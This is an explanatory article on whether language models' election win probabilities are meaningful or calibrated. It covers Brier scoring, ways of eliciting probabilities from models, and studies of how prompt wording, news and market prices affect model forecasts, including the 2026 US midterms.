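# Are the Win Probabilities That Language Models Give Election Candidates Meaningful or Calibrated?

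## What a win probability claims and how it is scored

A win probability is an estimate of how likely a candidate is to win an election, usually given as a percentage. Bookmakers, prediction markets and statisticians who work from polls have published them for years. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce them on request. For example, someone might paste a few news articles about a governor's race into a chatbot, ask for each candidate's chance of winning, and be told that the incumbent has a 62% chance and the challenger 38%.

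The 62% is a *stated probability*, the percentage a language model writes when someone asks how likely a candidate is to win. It came from a *bare prompt*, a question with perhaps some news text but no forecasting procedure around it. The builders of a *forecasting system* combine a language model with search, repeated runs, averaging or some later correction, and they score the system's answers on questions that have since resolved. A percentage from a bare prompt looks the same as one from a forecasting system or one that a statistician calculated from two hundred polls.

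### What "62%" would have to mean

A win probability could be a frequency, just as a coin that lands heads on half its tosses has a probability of heads of a half. This meaning fits elections badly because each election happens only once, and an event counted by itself has a frequency of either 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists the 2020 presidential election among events that nobody could repeat even in principle. Grouping a candidate with similar ones raises another problem, because the frequency then depends on the group chosen. The incumbent in the governor's race belongs with incumbent governors, with candidates three points ahead in October and with candidates whose party holds the White House, and each group has its own winning rate.

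Forecasters get around this by counting forecasts instead of elections. Take every occasion on which one method gave a candidate about 62%, and count how many of those candidates won. If about 62% of them did, and the same agreement holds at 30%, at 80% and so on, the method has good *calibration*: its stated probabilities match the frequencies of what happened. On this reading the 62% is a claim about the method's record. (The choice of class does not vanish altogether. A method can be calibrated over everything it has ever forecast and still run ten points too high for incumbents.)

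The other possible meaning is a price. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event through the bets that person would accept. If the incumbent's chance is 62%, then 62 cents is a fair price for a contract that pays a dollar if the incumbent wins and nothing otherwise. Prediction markets trade such contracts, and people often read the *market price* as a probability. Unlike a frequency, a price applies easily to a single election. A chatbot stakes nothing on its answer, so the reader has to imagine making the bet. A reader who accepts the 62% should be glad to buy the contract at 55 cents or sell it at 70.

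The prices for all the candidates also have to add up to a dollar, since otherwise a trader could combine bets into a certain profit. This requirement is weak, because 62 and 38 percent meet it and so do 3 and 97 percent. Choosing between those pairs still requires checking how often such numbers have turned out right.

A 50% win probability is also a claim in this sense. In 2024 the forecaster Nate Silver put the two presidential candidates at 50-50, and some readers took that as a refusal to forecast. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) compares such a forecast to the even line that Las Vegas bookmakers set when their best information is that two teams are evenly matched. The same 50% would be a poor forecast for a candidate 15 points ahead.

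### Why one result does not settle it

A single result can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The 62% forecast left a 38% chance that the incumbent would lose, so a loss would not prove it wrong, and a win would do little to confirm it.

For example, on the eve of the US midterms of November 2026, forecasters gave the Democrats quite different chances of winning control of the Senate. Stevenson (2026), in *Final Polls Reveal Democrats' Chances of Flipping the Senate*, reported 81.5% from Silver's site Silver Bulletin, 68% from VoteHub and 65% from Decision Desk HQ. Morris and Marriner (2026), in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, gave 79% for FiftyPlusOne, another polling and forecasting site. The Democrats won, 56 seats to 44. This result is very weak evidence about which forecast was best, because all four favoured the Democrats and the result was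 only 1.25 times as probable under the highest forecast as under the lowest (0.815 divided by 0.65). A forecast of 99% would have scored better than all four, but we could not have told from this one result whether it was justified or overconfident.

The seat count is more informative because it shows how far off each forecast was. Silver Bulletin had projected 53 Democratic seats on average and Decision Desk HQ 52, and both were too low. For a similar reason, statisticians forecast margins first and derive the chance of winning from them.

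### From a lead to a chance of winning

A *poll-based forecasting model* is a statistical model that turns polls and other data into a distribution of possible results, and so into a chance of winning. The core of it fits in one line. Suppose the polls and whatever else the modeller uses put a candidate 3 points ahead. The final margin will be 3 points plus some error. Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate loses only if the error is worse than minus 3, so

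chance of winning = Φ(lead ÷ standard deviation) = Φ(3 ÷ 4) ≈ 77%,

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 6 points instead of 4, the same lead gives Φ(3 ÷ 6), or about 69%. Nothing about the candidates or the polls has changed between the two calculations, only the modeller's opinion of how wrong polls tend to be.

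| Expected lead | Chance of winning, standard deviation 4 | Chance of winning, standard deviation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 60% | 57% |
| 3 points | 77% | 69% |
| 6 points | 93% | 84% |
| 10 points | 99% | 95% |

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the lead that a probability implies. A 62% chance corresponds to a lead of 1.2 points if the standard deviation is 4, and 1.8 points if it is 6. If the pasted articles put the incumbent 3 points ahead, 62% is consistent with that lead only if the standard deviation is nearly 10 points or there is some reason to expect the lead to shrink.

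The size of the error has to be estimated from past elections. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) found that Democrats in 2026 beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average. In elections since 1998, the usual miss, in either party's favour, has been about 2.8 points. These are averages over many races, and the miss in a single race can be larger. It was nearly 10 points in Georgia's Senate race and about 9 in the Texas and North Carolina Senate races. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that Republicans led the final averages for governor of Texas and for a Senate seat in South Carolina, but Democrats won both.

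Accuracy also varies by pollster. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) found that in six Senate toss-ups, average errors on the margin between the candidates ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times/Siena poll to 7.15 for Emerson, although some of these averages cover only four races. The "margin of error" that a news article prints beside a poll can't replace such a record. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that found US state polls missed the results by about twice their stated margins.

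A working model is more complicated than the one-line formula. FiftyPlusOne's model, which it described at length in August 2026, estimates each race separately from polls, from "fundamentals" (how the seat has voted, whether an incumbent is running, and the candidates' experience and fundraising), and from the ratings of professional race analysts. In the polling estimate, the modellers give older polls less weight, correct for firms whose results habitually lean toward one party, and shift polls sponsored by a campaign or partisan group about 2 points away from the sponsor's side. They then combine the three estimates, weighting them by past accuracy. On Election Day, a typical House forecast is roughly half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% ratings.

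These steps produce an expected margin. The modellers report that they spent the most time on estimating its error. They reran the model on every election cycle since 2006, using only information available at each date, and collected about 100,000 forecast errors, one per seat per week. They used these to estimate the typical error at each level (the country, chamber, region, state, group of similar districts and single race) and how much it grows with the time left before the vote. They then simulate 40,000 elections, each time drawing a set of errors and adding them to the expected margins. A candidate who wins 28,000 of the 40,000 has a 70% chance of winning. The modellers acknowledge that the 100,000 forecast errors come from only about ten elections, so they allow for extreme errors.

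Such a model should have a separate term for the national error because polls tend to miss in the same direction everywhere. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris counted in 2026. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) likewise found that final averages got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Consider a party that must win four races and has a 77% chance in each. It wins all four about 36% of the time if the errors are independent, but 77% of the time if one common error moves all four races together. Someone with good probabilities for each race can therefore be badly wrong about who will control the chamber if they ignore the shared error.

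Gelman and colleagues argue that predicting the winner directly, which is what people ask chatbots to do, throws away information about the margin. Landslides are easy to call, so calling them correctly reveals little about how good a method is. A near tie is so close to a coin flip that naming the winner deserves no more credit than a lucky guess. Forecasters who predict vote share can learn from the size of their error in every election.

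Readers often confuse a candidate's chance of winning with their expected share of the vote. A 60% chance of winning means a near tie, whereas 60% of the vote is a landslide. On 1 September 2020 The Economist's model expected Joe Biden to get 54% of the two-party vote and gave him an 87% chance of winning. Gelman and colleagues reproduce that chance from the expected share by assuming that Biden needed 51.7% of the national vote to carry the electoral college, and that the forecast share has a standard deviation of 2 points (4 points on the margin between the candidates, since each point one gains the other loses). His chance of winning is then Φ((54 − 51.7) ÷ 2), or 87.5%. If the expected share were half a point lower, the chance would fall to 81.6%. If the share stayed at 54% but the standard deviation were 3 points, the chance would be 78%. In this example, one percentage point of win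 probability corresponds to about a tenth of a point of vote share, a difference far too small for any poll to measure.

### The Brier score

Checking calibration means sorting forecasts into groups and comparing frequencies. For a single number, forecasters mostly use the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for forecasts of rain. Take the gap between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *y* (1 if the candidate won, 0 if not), square it, and average over all *N* forecasts:

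Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A 62% forecast scores 0.144 if the candidate wins and 0.384 if the candidate loses. A forecast made with certainty scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome, so its scores for a two-way event are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. Anyone comparing scores from different papers has to check which version each one used.

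Brier wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by stating a probability he did not believe. Suppose a candidate's true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the score on average.

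A Brier score mixes several things together, and in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) Murphy separated them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the terms, Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* groups all forecasts with the same stated probability and finds the share of winners in each group.

- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its share of winners, with larger groups counting for more. It measures miscalibration, so despite the name a low value is good.
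- **Resolution** is the average squared gap between a group's share of winners and the share in the whole set, again with larger groups counting for more. It measures how well the forecasts separate candidates who win from candidates who lose.
- **Uncertainty** is b(1 − b), where *b* is the *base rate*, the share of winners in the whole set. It depends on the races and not at all on the forecaster.

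Take ten candidates in ten separate races. A forecaster gives each of them 80%, and six win. Each winner costs 0.04 and each loser 0.64, which averages to 0.28. Reliability is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, resolution is 0 because there is only one group, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The forecaster backed more winners than losers and still did worse than the 0.25 that anyone could have had by stating 50% every time. Other forecasters might have treated the same ten races differently:

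| Forecasts for the ten candidates | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for everyone | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 60% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, of whom four win; 40% for five, of whom two win | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 60% for the six winners; 40% for the four losers | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

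Ten races are far too few to establish anything about a real forecaster, but the arithmetic is the same for a thousand.

A forecaster who gives every candidate a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated if 60% of them win, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell who will win. Meteorologists have long known about this problem. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) remarks that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to be informative. Calibration is even easier to achieve in two-candidate elections. If both candidates in every race are scored, exactly half of them win, so a program that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated without using any news. A claim that a chatbot is "well calibrated on elections" therefore means little unless its resolution, which measures how well its forecasts separate winners from losers, is also reported.

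The forecaster in the last row of the table has the opposite fault. It separated winners from losers without a mistake but gave probabilities too close to 50%, and it has both the worst calibration in the table and the best score. This fault is also easier to fix. Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. This correction, called *recalibration*, adjusts stated probabilities by a rule fitted to earlier forecasts and their outcomes. If a method's 60% candidates nearly always win, one can learn to read its 60% as 95%. Recalibration can't help a forecaster who gave every candidate 60%, because those forecasts don't distinguish winners from losers.

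The decomposition can mislead when the sample is small. If ten forecasts use ten different percentages, each group contains one candidate, so its share of winners is 0 or 1, and resolution reaches its maximum even if the percentages were random. Analysts avoid this by pooling neighbouring values into bins, such as 60% to 70%, but the terms then no longer add up exactly to the score.

Whether a Brier score is good depends on how hard the races were to predict. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested language models on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compared each model with a constant forecast of the base rate. On the more recent questions, the constant forecast scored about 0.216 because the outcomes were not evenly split. A model that scored 0.21 on those questions would clearly beat the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, but would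 barely improve on the base rate.

Siegert points out that the base rate can itself be too easy a reference. Congressional elections are a good example, because most seats are safe for one party. In tests on past elections, FiftyPlusOne's model has a Brier score of 0.029 for the House and 0.049 for the Senate. Its favourites won in 96.2% of the House forecasts, so giving every favourite a 96.2% chance would have scored about 0.037. In the Senate, giving every favourite a 95.3% chance would have scored about 0.045, slightly better than the model. This rule has an unfair advantage because it uses success rates that nobody knew beforehand, and the Senate result depends on eight upsets in 170 forecasts. Still, a chatbot that scored 0.05 across all of Congress might know only which seats are safe.

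## How a language model turns news text into a percentage

A language model writes one *token* (a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark) at a time. If someone pastes the articles about the governor's race into a chatbot and asks for the incumbent's chance of winning, the model uses all of that text to compute a probability for every token that could come next. When it reaches the percentage, it might give "60" a probability of 0.40, "62" a probability of 0.35 and "70" a probability of 0.25. The software running the model then draws one of them at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it (in this case "62") to the text and moves on to the next token.

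We can get a win probability from a language model by asking it to write one, by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or by asking it many times who will win and counting the answers. These methods can give very different probabilities, even with the same model and articles.

### Asking the model to write a number

The simplest way to get a percentage from a language model is to ask for one, and this is the only practical way for most people who use a chatbot. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a typical request as their baseline in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They asked for a probability between 0% and 100%, in the form "Forecast: X%", and then gave the question.

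A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of human writing, and it isn't obvious why this should make the percentages it writes accurate. In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4 for bare probabilities on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. One commenter, Sune, pointed out that if a model continued a story about an event many times, the share of continuations with a given ending might be well calibrated, provided the training text reports such endings faithfully. But a written percentage is itself predicted text, so a model that predicts human text well will write the percentages that people write, whether or not those people are good at forecasting. Another commenter, justinpombrio, added that if people round to the nearest 10%, the model will too. Of the 24 sample forecasts in the post, 23 are multiples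 of 10% and 11 are exactly 50%, including one for Max Verstappen to win a Formula 1 race in 2023, which he did.

Current models undergo extensive further training, in which developers reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer, and they compute the final number from text that includes this working, so the percentage can be the result of an actual calculation. It can also be a number that merely seems plausible for an incumbent with a small lead, and a reader can't tell which from the percentage alone.

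The kind of question also affects the percentage. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely everyday statements were, before and after one new piece of information. Single direct answers clustered at the extremes of the scale. When Jhang instead asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them, extreme answers became less common in all 15 model set-ups, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. On questions about future events, by contrast, Schoenegger and colleagues found that the typical forecast from older models was close to 50%.

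### Reading the probabilities of words

A developer who can see the token probabilities can average all the numbers the model might have written, weighting each by its probability, instead of using only the token that the software drew. In the example above, this gives 0.40 × 60 + 0.35 × 62 + 0.25 × 70, or 63.2%. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) did this with the five most likely tokens. The method failed with some models because not all five tokens were numbers.

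The developer's other option is to ask the model who will win, without requesting a percentage, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two candidates' names as the next word. If the incumbent's name has a probability of 0.8 and the challenger's 0.2, the developer reports that the incumbent has an 80% chance of winning.

Both options have practical problems. Some models write "62" as a "6" followed by a "2", so the developer has to multiply the probability of "6" by the probability that "2" follows it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses this method, and counts a lone "2" as the number 2 only if the answer ends there, because it could otherwise be the start of "20". Companies that sell access to models often reveal only the few most likely tokens. The same paper drops cases where the visible answers cover less than 90% of the total probability.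 Names cause a similar problem because "Smith", "Governor Smith" and "the incumbent" are different strings that refer to one person.

### Counting answers over repeated runs

Someone who can't see a model's token probabilities can ask it "Who will win?" a hundred times and count how often it names each candidate. If the model answers immediately with a name, each count estimates the probability the model assigns to that name. If the model reasons first, each count measures how often its reasoning leads to that candidate.

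The result also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives one candidate's name a probability of 0.80 and the other's 0.20, the first name comes up about 80 times in a hundred at a temperature of 1, 94 times at 0.5 and almost every time at 0.2, even though the model and the election are the same.

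*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared counting a model's repeated answers with asking it directly for probabilities, using air travel destinations instead of candidates. When the model named one destination at a time, its answers were concentrated on a few destinations, at both low and high temperatures. When it wrote out probabilities for the whole range, they were spread much more widely. The paper's explanation is that repeated choices show which single option the model would pick, while a written distribution shows how likely it rates each option. The same thing should happen with candidates, although travel preferences aren't forecasts. A model that puts the incumbent at 62% could still name the incumbent every time, because the incumbent is the most likely winner.

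(Forecasting systems also use repeated runs, but they usually average the percentages that the model writes. This smooths out the luck of the draw and does not turn a count of names into a probability.)

### Why confidence in a word is not confidence in an event

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the most careful account of these disagreements. They imagine a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that continues a sentence about the coin will reproduce how often people write "heads", and models have a strong habit of writing it even for a fair coin. A model that has to predict a toss should answer "heads" every time, because that maximises its chance of being right. Only a request for the probability itself has the coin's actual bias as its correct answer. The same distinction applies to the governor's race, supposing that the incumbent's true chance is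 62%:

| Request | What a perfect model would write |
|---|---|
| Continue the story: "The winner of the race was" | The incumbent's name as often as such stories contain it |
| "Who will win? Answer with a name." | The incumbent's name every time |
| "What is the incumbent's chance of winning?" | "62%" every time |

In the middle row, the perfect model gives the incumbent's name a probability of 100%, and anyone who reads this as a win probability will conclude that the incumbent is certain to win.

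Wagner and Abend give two conditions for the probability of a word to match the probability of an event. The model's estimate of the event has to be right, and the model has to choose its answers at random in proportion to that estimate. The second condition conflicts with training that rewards correct answers, since a model that names the underdog 38% of the time will be wrong more often than one that always names the favorite. They conclude that much of what researchers have called overconfidence in word probabilities is a category error, because nobody should have expected the two probabilities to agree.

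Continuing a story doesn't avoid the problem, because writers don't mention things in proportion to how often they occur. Earlier work found that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Similarly, close races and surprising challengers get more articles than safe incumbents.

Some evidence does suggest that token probabilities carry information about the probability a model would state. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared written probabilities with token probabilities on difficult science exam questions and found broadly similar patterns, though the token probabilities were noisier and differed moderately from the written ones. This may not hold for upcoming elections, because exam questions already have right answers.

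Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model to write a percentage. They acknowledge that these percentages are often poorly calibrated, but they argue that better knowledge and reasoning would improve them, whereas a model that was better at predicting winners would give the favourite's name a probability even closer to 100%.

### An election forecast from word probabilities

Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) used word probabilities to forecast the 2024 US presidential election in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, a paper dated the day before the vote. They asked a model what percentage of the vote a candidate would win in a given state, and told it to reply with a single whole number. They treated the probability of each number as the chance that the candidate would get that share of the vote, so a probability of 0.3 for "51" would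 mean a 30% chance of getting 51%.

For each state, the researchers then calculated how often a number drawn from one candidate's distribution would exceed a number drawn from the other's, and they called this the candidate's chance of winning the state. They combined the states into a distribution of electoral votes. For 2024, the average result was 303 votes for Kamala Harris and 235 for Donald Trump. Harris won in 95% of cases, but Trump won the actual election.

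There is good reason to distrust this method besides its one miss. The spread of the number tokens measures how unsure the model is about which number to write. Bradshaw and colleagues used it to measure how far the vote might differ from expectations, as a poll-based forecasting model uses a standard deviation. These two kinds of uncertainty can differ greatly, as their test on the 2020 election shows. The model's numbers were within half a point of the actual shares on average, and in most states more than 90% of the probability lay within a point of the actual share. The spread was narrow because the model had memorized the 2020 results from its training data.

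The calculation also treats the two candidates' shares as independent, although a vote gained by one is usually a vote lost by the other. Suppose the model expects 51% to 49%, with a standard deviation of 2 points on each share. If the shares are independent, the leader's chance of winning is Φ(2 ÷ 2.8), or 76%. If they move in opposite directions, as in a two-party race, it is Φ(2 ÷ 4), or 69%. The calculation treats the states as independent too, which leaves out the shared national error and makes the overall forecast even more confident.

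Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledged that the model leaned toward Democrats in swing states. They also simulated contests between politicians who never faced each other, and Democrats were strong favourites in nearly all of them. The main exception was Trump in 2016, whose victory the model had presumably memorised. The model's answers left out recent news because of its training cutoff. The researchers suggested adding current information to the prompt, as someone does by pasting in articles.

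### What rewording the request does

Many prompting guides suggest that a better-worded request gets a better answer. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this by comparing a baseline request with 37 alternatives on four models, using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. Some alternatives told the model to reason step by step, some told it to begin with the historical frequency of similar events, and others made an emotional appeal or offered it a tip.

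Almost none of the alternative prompts improved the forecasts. The best one asked how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases. It lowered the Brier score by 0.014, which was indistinguishable from chance in the main analysis. A simpler and less cautious analysis found small gains from three prompts, two of which drew on base rates or frequencies. Two prompts clearly made the forecasts worse. One asked for explicit "Bayesian reasoning", in which the model starts from a prior probability and updates it, and raised the Brier score by 0.030. The other had the model propose several answers, evaluate them and select the best, and raised the score by 0.033.

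A second study added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried 18 longer prompts. Some combined the more promising ideas, and some came from published forecasting research or from prompt-writing tools sold by AI companies. None reliably improved accuracy, and one, written by experienced human forecasters and built on conditional odds, made it worse by 0.023.

Rewording the prompt did change the forecasts. For the same questions, the average forecast was 38.4% under a prompt that combined base rates with frequencies and 50% under one built on conditional odds. In the first study, the average distance from 50% ranged from 11.9 points under a prompt that warned about anchoring to 19.9 points under one that used Bayesian reasoning. Someone who tries five wordings on the governor's race may well get five different percentages, and this study gives little reason to prefer any one of them.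 The models date from 2024 and had no news to read, so current ones may respond differently.

### What in the articles moves the number

A typical article about a race contains a poll or two, perhaps some betting odds, an expert rating such as "leans Republican", quotations from strategists and several adjectives. Usually all of these favour the same candidate, so a chatbot that answers 62% might have used any of them.

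*Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) describes the same difficulty with company news, where good results tend to come with rising share prices and cheerful commentary. Its experiment changes one factor at a time. It holds a company's earnings fixed and changes what analysts had expected, and separately reverses the tone of the commentary or the recent direction of the share price. A researcher could do the same with an election article by keeping the poll at 3 points, rewriting the upbeat paragraph about the incumbent's rallies as a gloomy one, and asking the model again. If the answer falls from 62% to 50%, the paragraph's tone had a large effect on the first answer.

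How an article attributes information can also affect the percentage. In Jhang's experiment, adding one sentence moved the stated probability in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, depending on the model. When "Someone said that" introduced the same sentence, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the 15 set-ups, and in several of them the probability also moved the wrong way more often. It is reasonable to discount hearsay, but Jhang's data don't show how large the discount should be. The experiment suggests that "a strategist said the race is tightening" and "the race is tightening" may produce different percentages.

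The amount of coverage is a more worrying influence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims from invented sources and found that they generally favoured the sources with more credible reputations, but also had a repetition bias, which the researchers had to train away. According to Jhang's review of earlier work, repeating a claim from a low-credibility source could even reverse a model's preference. News outlets often repeat the same story. If one surprising poll produces eight articles and someone pastes in all eight, a model may treat them as more evidence than the one poll provides.

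Some news articles already contain a probability that a language model can use. Tully's *New from top data scientist's (non-AI) Senate model* (31 October 2026) reported a statistical forecast that gave Republicans a one-in-six chance of keeping the Senate. A chatbot that reads this article can subtract to get an 83% chance for the Democrats. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an existing market price or crowd forecast as the most powerful single input for questions that have one.

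### Polls without a polling error

A poll is less direct evidence, because turning a lead into a chance of winning requires an estimate of polling error. A model asked only for a probability can write "62%" without making that estimate.

A reasoning model may attempt the calculation anyway. It might recall that polls in governors' races often miss by several points, assume a typical error and calculate the probability from it. A user can also ask for the expected margin and its standard deviation and check that the percentage follows from them, which at least shows how large an error the model assumed. But that standard deviation is still only recalled or guessed, whereas FiftyPlusOne's modellers estimated theirs from past errors.

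The articles may also supply a misleading margin of error. Suppose a newspaper prints a margin of plus or minus 3 points on each candidate's share. The standard deviation of the lead is then roughly 3 points, and a model that uses this figure will give an incumbent with a 3-point lead a chance of Φ(3 ÷ 3), or 84%. If actual errors are about twice the size that printed margins imply, as the study cited by Gelman and colleagues found for US state polls, the chance is 69%, and the model's answer is 15 points too high even though its arithmetic is correct.

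A language model can also help build a statistical forecast. *How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch* (Ebanks, 2026) describes ElectIt, a forecast of the 2026 midterms that Ebanks made with the political scientists Gary King and Jonathan Katz. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote all the code for the site, while the three researchers supplied the ideas and the mathematical reasoning. Unlike a chatbot's 62%, a percentage on ElectIt's map comes from a poll-based or similar statistical method in code that anyone can rerun.

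### Ten chatbots with and without the polls

If a chatbot takes its answer from polls and betting prices in the text, removing them should change the answer. Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, the writer David B. Wheeler tried this with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Mistral, Perplexity, Meta's chatbot and Qwen, and reported the results in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026). He told each one to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model, and then to pick who would win the House and the Senate. All ten picked the Democrats for both. Wheeler was unimpressed, because the chatbots had read the same few websites and had in effect given him one opinion.

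He then ran the questions again, but forbade polls, markets and forecasting sites and asked for a number. The House answers barely changed, and all ten still favoured the Democrats, with probabilities from 68% to 92%. The president's party nearly always loses House seats at a midterm, and the Republican majority was thin, so history alone suggested the same result as the polls.

For the Senate, six of the ten chatbots switched to favoring the Republicans. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Meta's chatbot gave them a 55% to 65% chance of keeping control. Their explanations were that the Democrats needed four more seats and that most of the Republican seats at stake were in safely Republican states. Claude, Kimi, Mistral and Qwen still favored the Democrats, though of these only Qwen's answer seemed confident.

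The Democrats won the Senate, as the answers with polls had predicted, while six of the answers without polls had favoured the Republicans. A forecast of 60% for the Republicans scores 0.36 on this result, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. It may still have been reasonable, because someone who knew only the map and the history might well have made the Republicans slight favourites.

The test is better evidence about where the answers came from. For those six chatbots, the Democratic pick in the first round depended on other people's polls and forecasts. The reasoning in the second round also shows what can go wrong without current information. Meta's chatbot used the 2024 map of Senate seats, and another listed Maine's governorship as a Democratic gain although a Democrat already held it. Perplexity, which searches the web by default, had live numbers available and still switched to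 the Republicans once Wheeler told it not to rely on forecasters, so the instruction may have mattered more than any missing information.

This was one writer's test of one election, without a track record of scored forecasts. The writer also asked for picks in the first round and probabilities in the second, so the polls were not the only difference between the rounds. A chatbot's pick could change even if its estimate of the Democrats' chances fell only from 51% to 45%. In a cleaner test, the writer would ask for a percentage in both rounds and repeat each request.

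### When added news helps and when it hurts

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, varied the news more systematically. They took 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six categories, all about events after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question once with no news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created.

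News helped in some categories and hurt in others. With news, all four models had better Brier scores on sports, and all four had worse ones on entertainment. In politics, which included elections along with policy and party questions, the results were split:

| Model | Correct answers in politics, without news | With news | Brier score, without news | With news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 64% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
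| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 68% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 68% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 72% | 0.21 | 0.18 |

With 25 questions, each answer counts for 4 percentage points, so these changes amount to only one or two questions per model. That is too few to show whether news helps with political forecasts.

Karkar and Chopra asked each model for a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1. Their Brier score formula treats the confidence as the probability of yes, but some answers don't fit this. In one example, a model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.34, which looks like a 34% chance of yes. In another, a model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.85, which they describe as high confidence and which must mean an 85% chance of no. Treating 0.85 as the probability of yes gives that correct answer a penalty of 0.72 instead of 0.02.

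Judging by the published numbers, this seems to have happened often. On geopolitics questions without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the answers right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Some of the probabilities must therefore have meant something else. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a pick and a confidence should check which outcome the confidence refers to.

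The individual failures are more informative than the averages. Karkar and Chopra identified three ways in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one:

- **Recency bias.** Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a certain day, a model without news said no, because the date was near and the index had been struggling to pass 6,000. With headlines about record highs, it switched to yes.
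- **Rumour overweighting.** Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model without news said no. It switched after reading that such an increase was "likely", although the question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline.
- **Definition drift.** Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model without news took MATS for an academic programme, correctly. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered a question about that instead.

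All three have counterparts in elections. A week of stories about a challenger's momentum can outweigh months of steady polls, a model can mistake a report that a candidate may withdraw for an actual withdrawal, and a search for a common surname can return articles about the wrong race. Karkar and Chopra also had to remove articles that search tools had returned despite the date limit, because some effectively revealed the result.

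### Copying the price or improving on it

An accurate forecast can be useless to someone who already has the same number. If the market price for the incumbent is 80 cents and a chatbot that has seen the price answers 80%, the chatbot will score exactly as well as the market, but averaging the two still gives 80%. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) argues that a model adds value to an outside forecast only if its disagreements with that forecast correct the forecast's errors. A model that is less accurate than the market overall can still do this, but one that copies the market exactly can't, because it never disagrees.

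Language models do sometimes copy market prices. The forecasting company Good Judgment points out in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. The figure comes from *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger for the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench. That post listed GPT-4.5 as the best-performing model in its sample. Good Judgment complains that nobody has established whether the highest-ranked systems since then forecast independently or repackage market prices.

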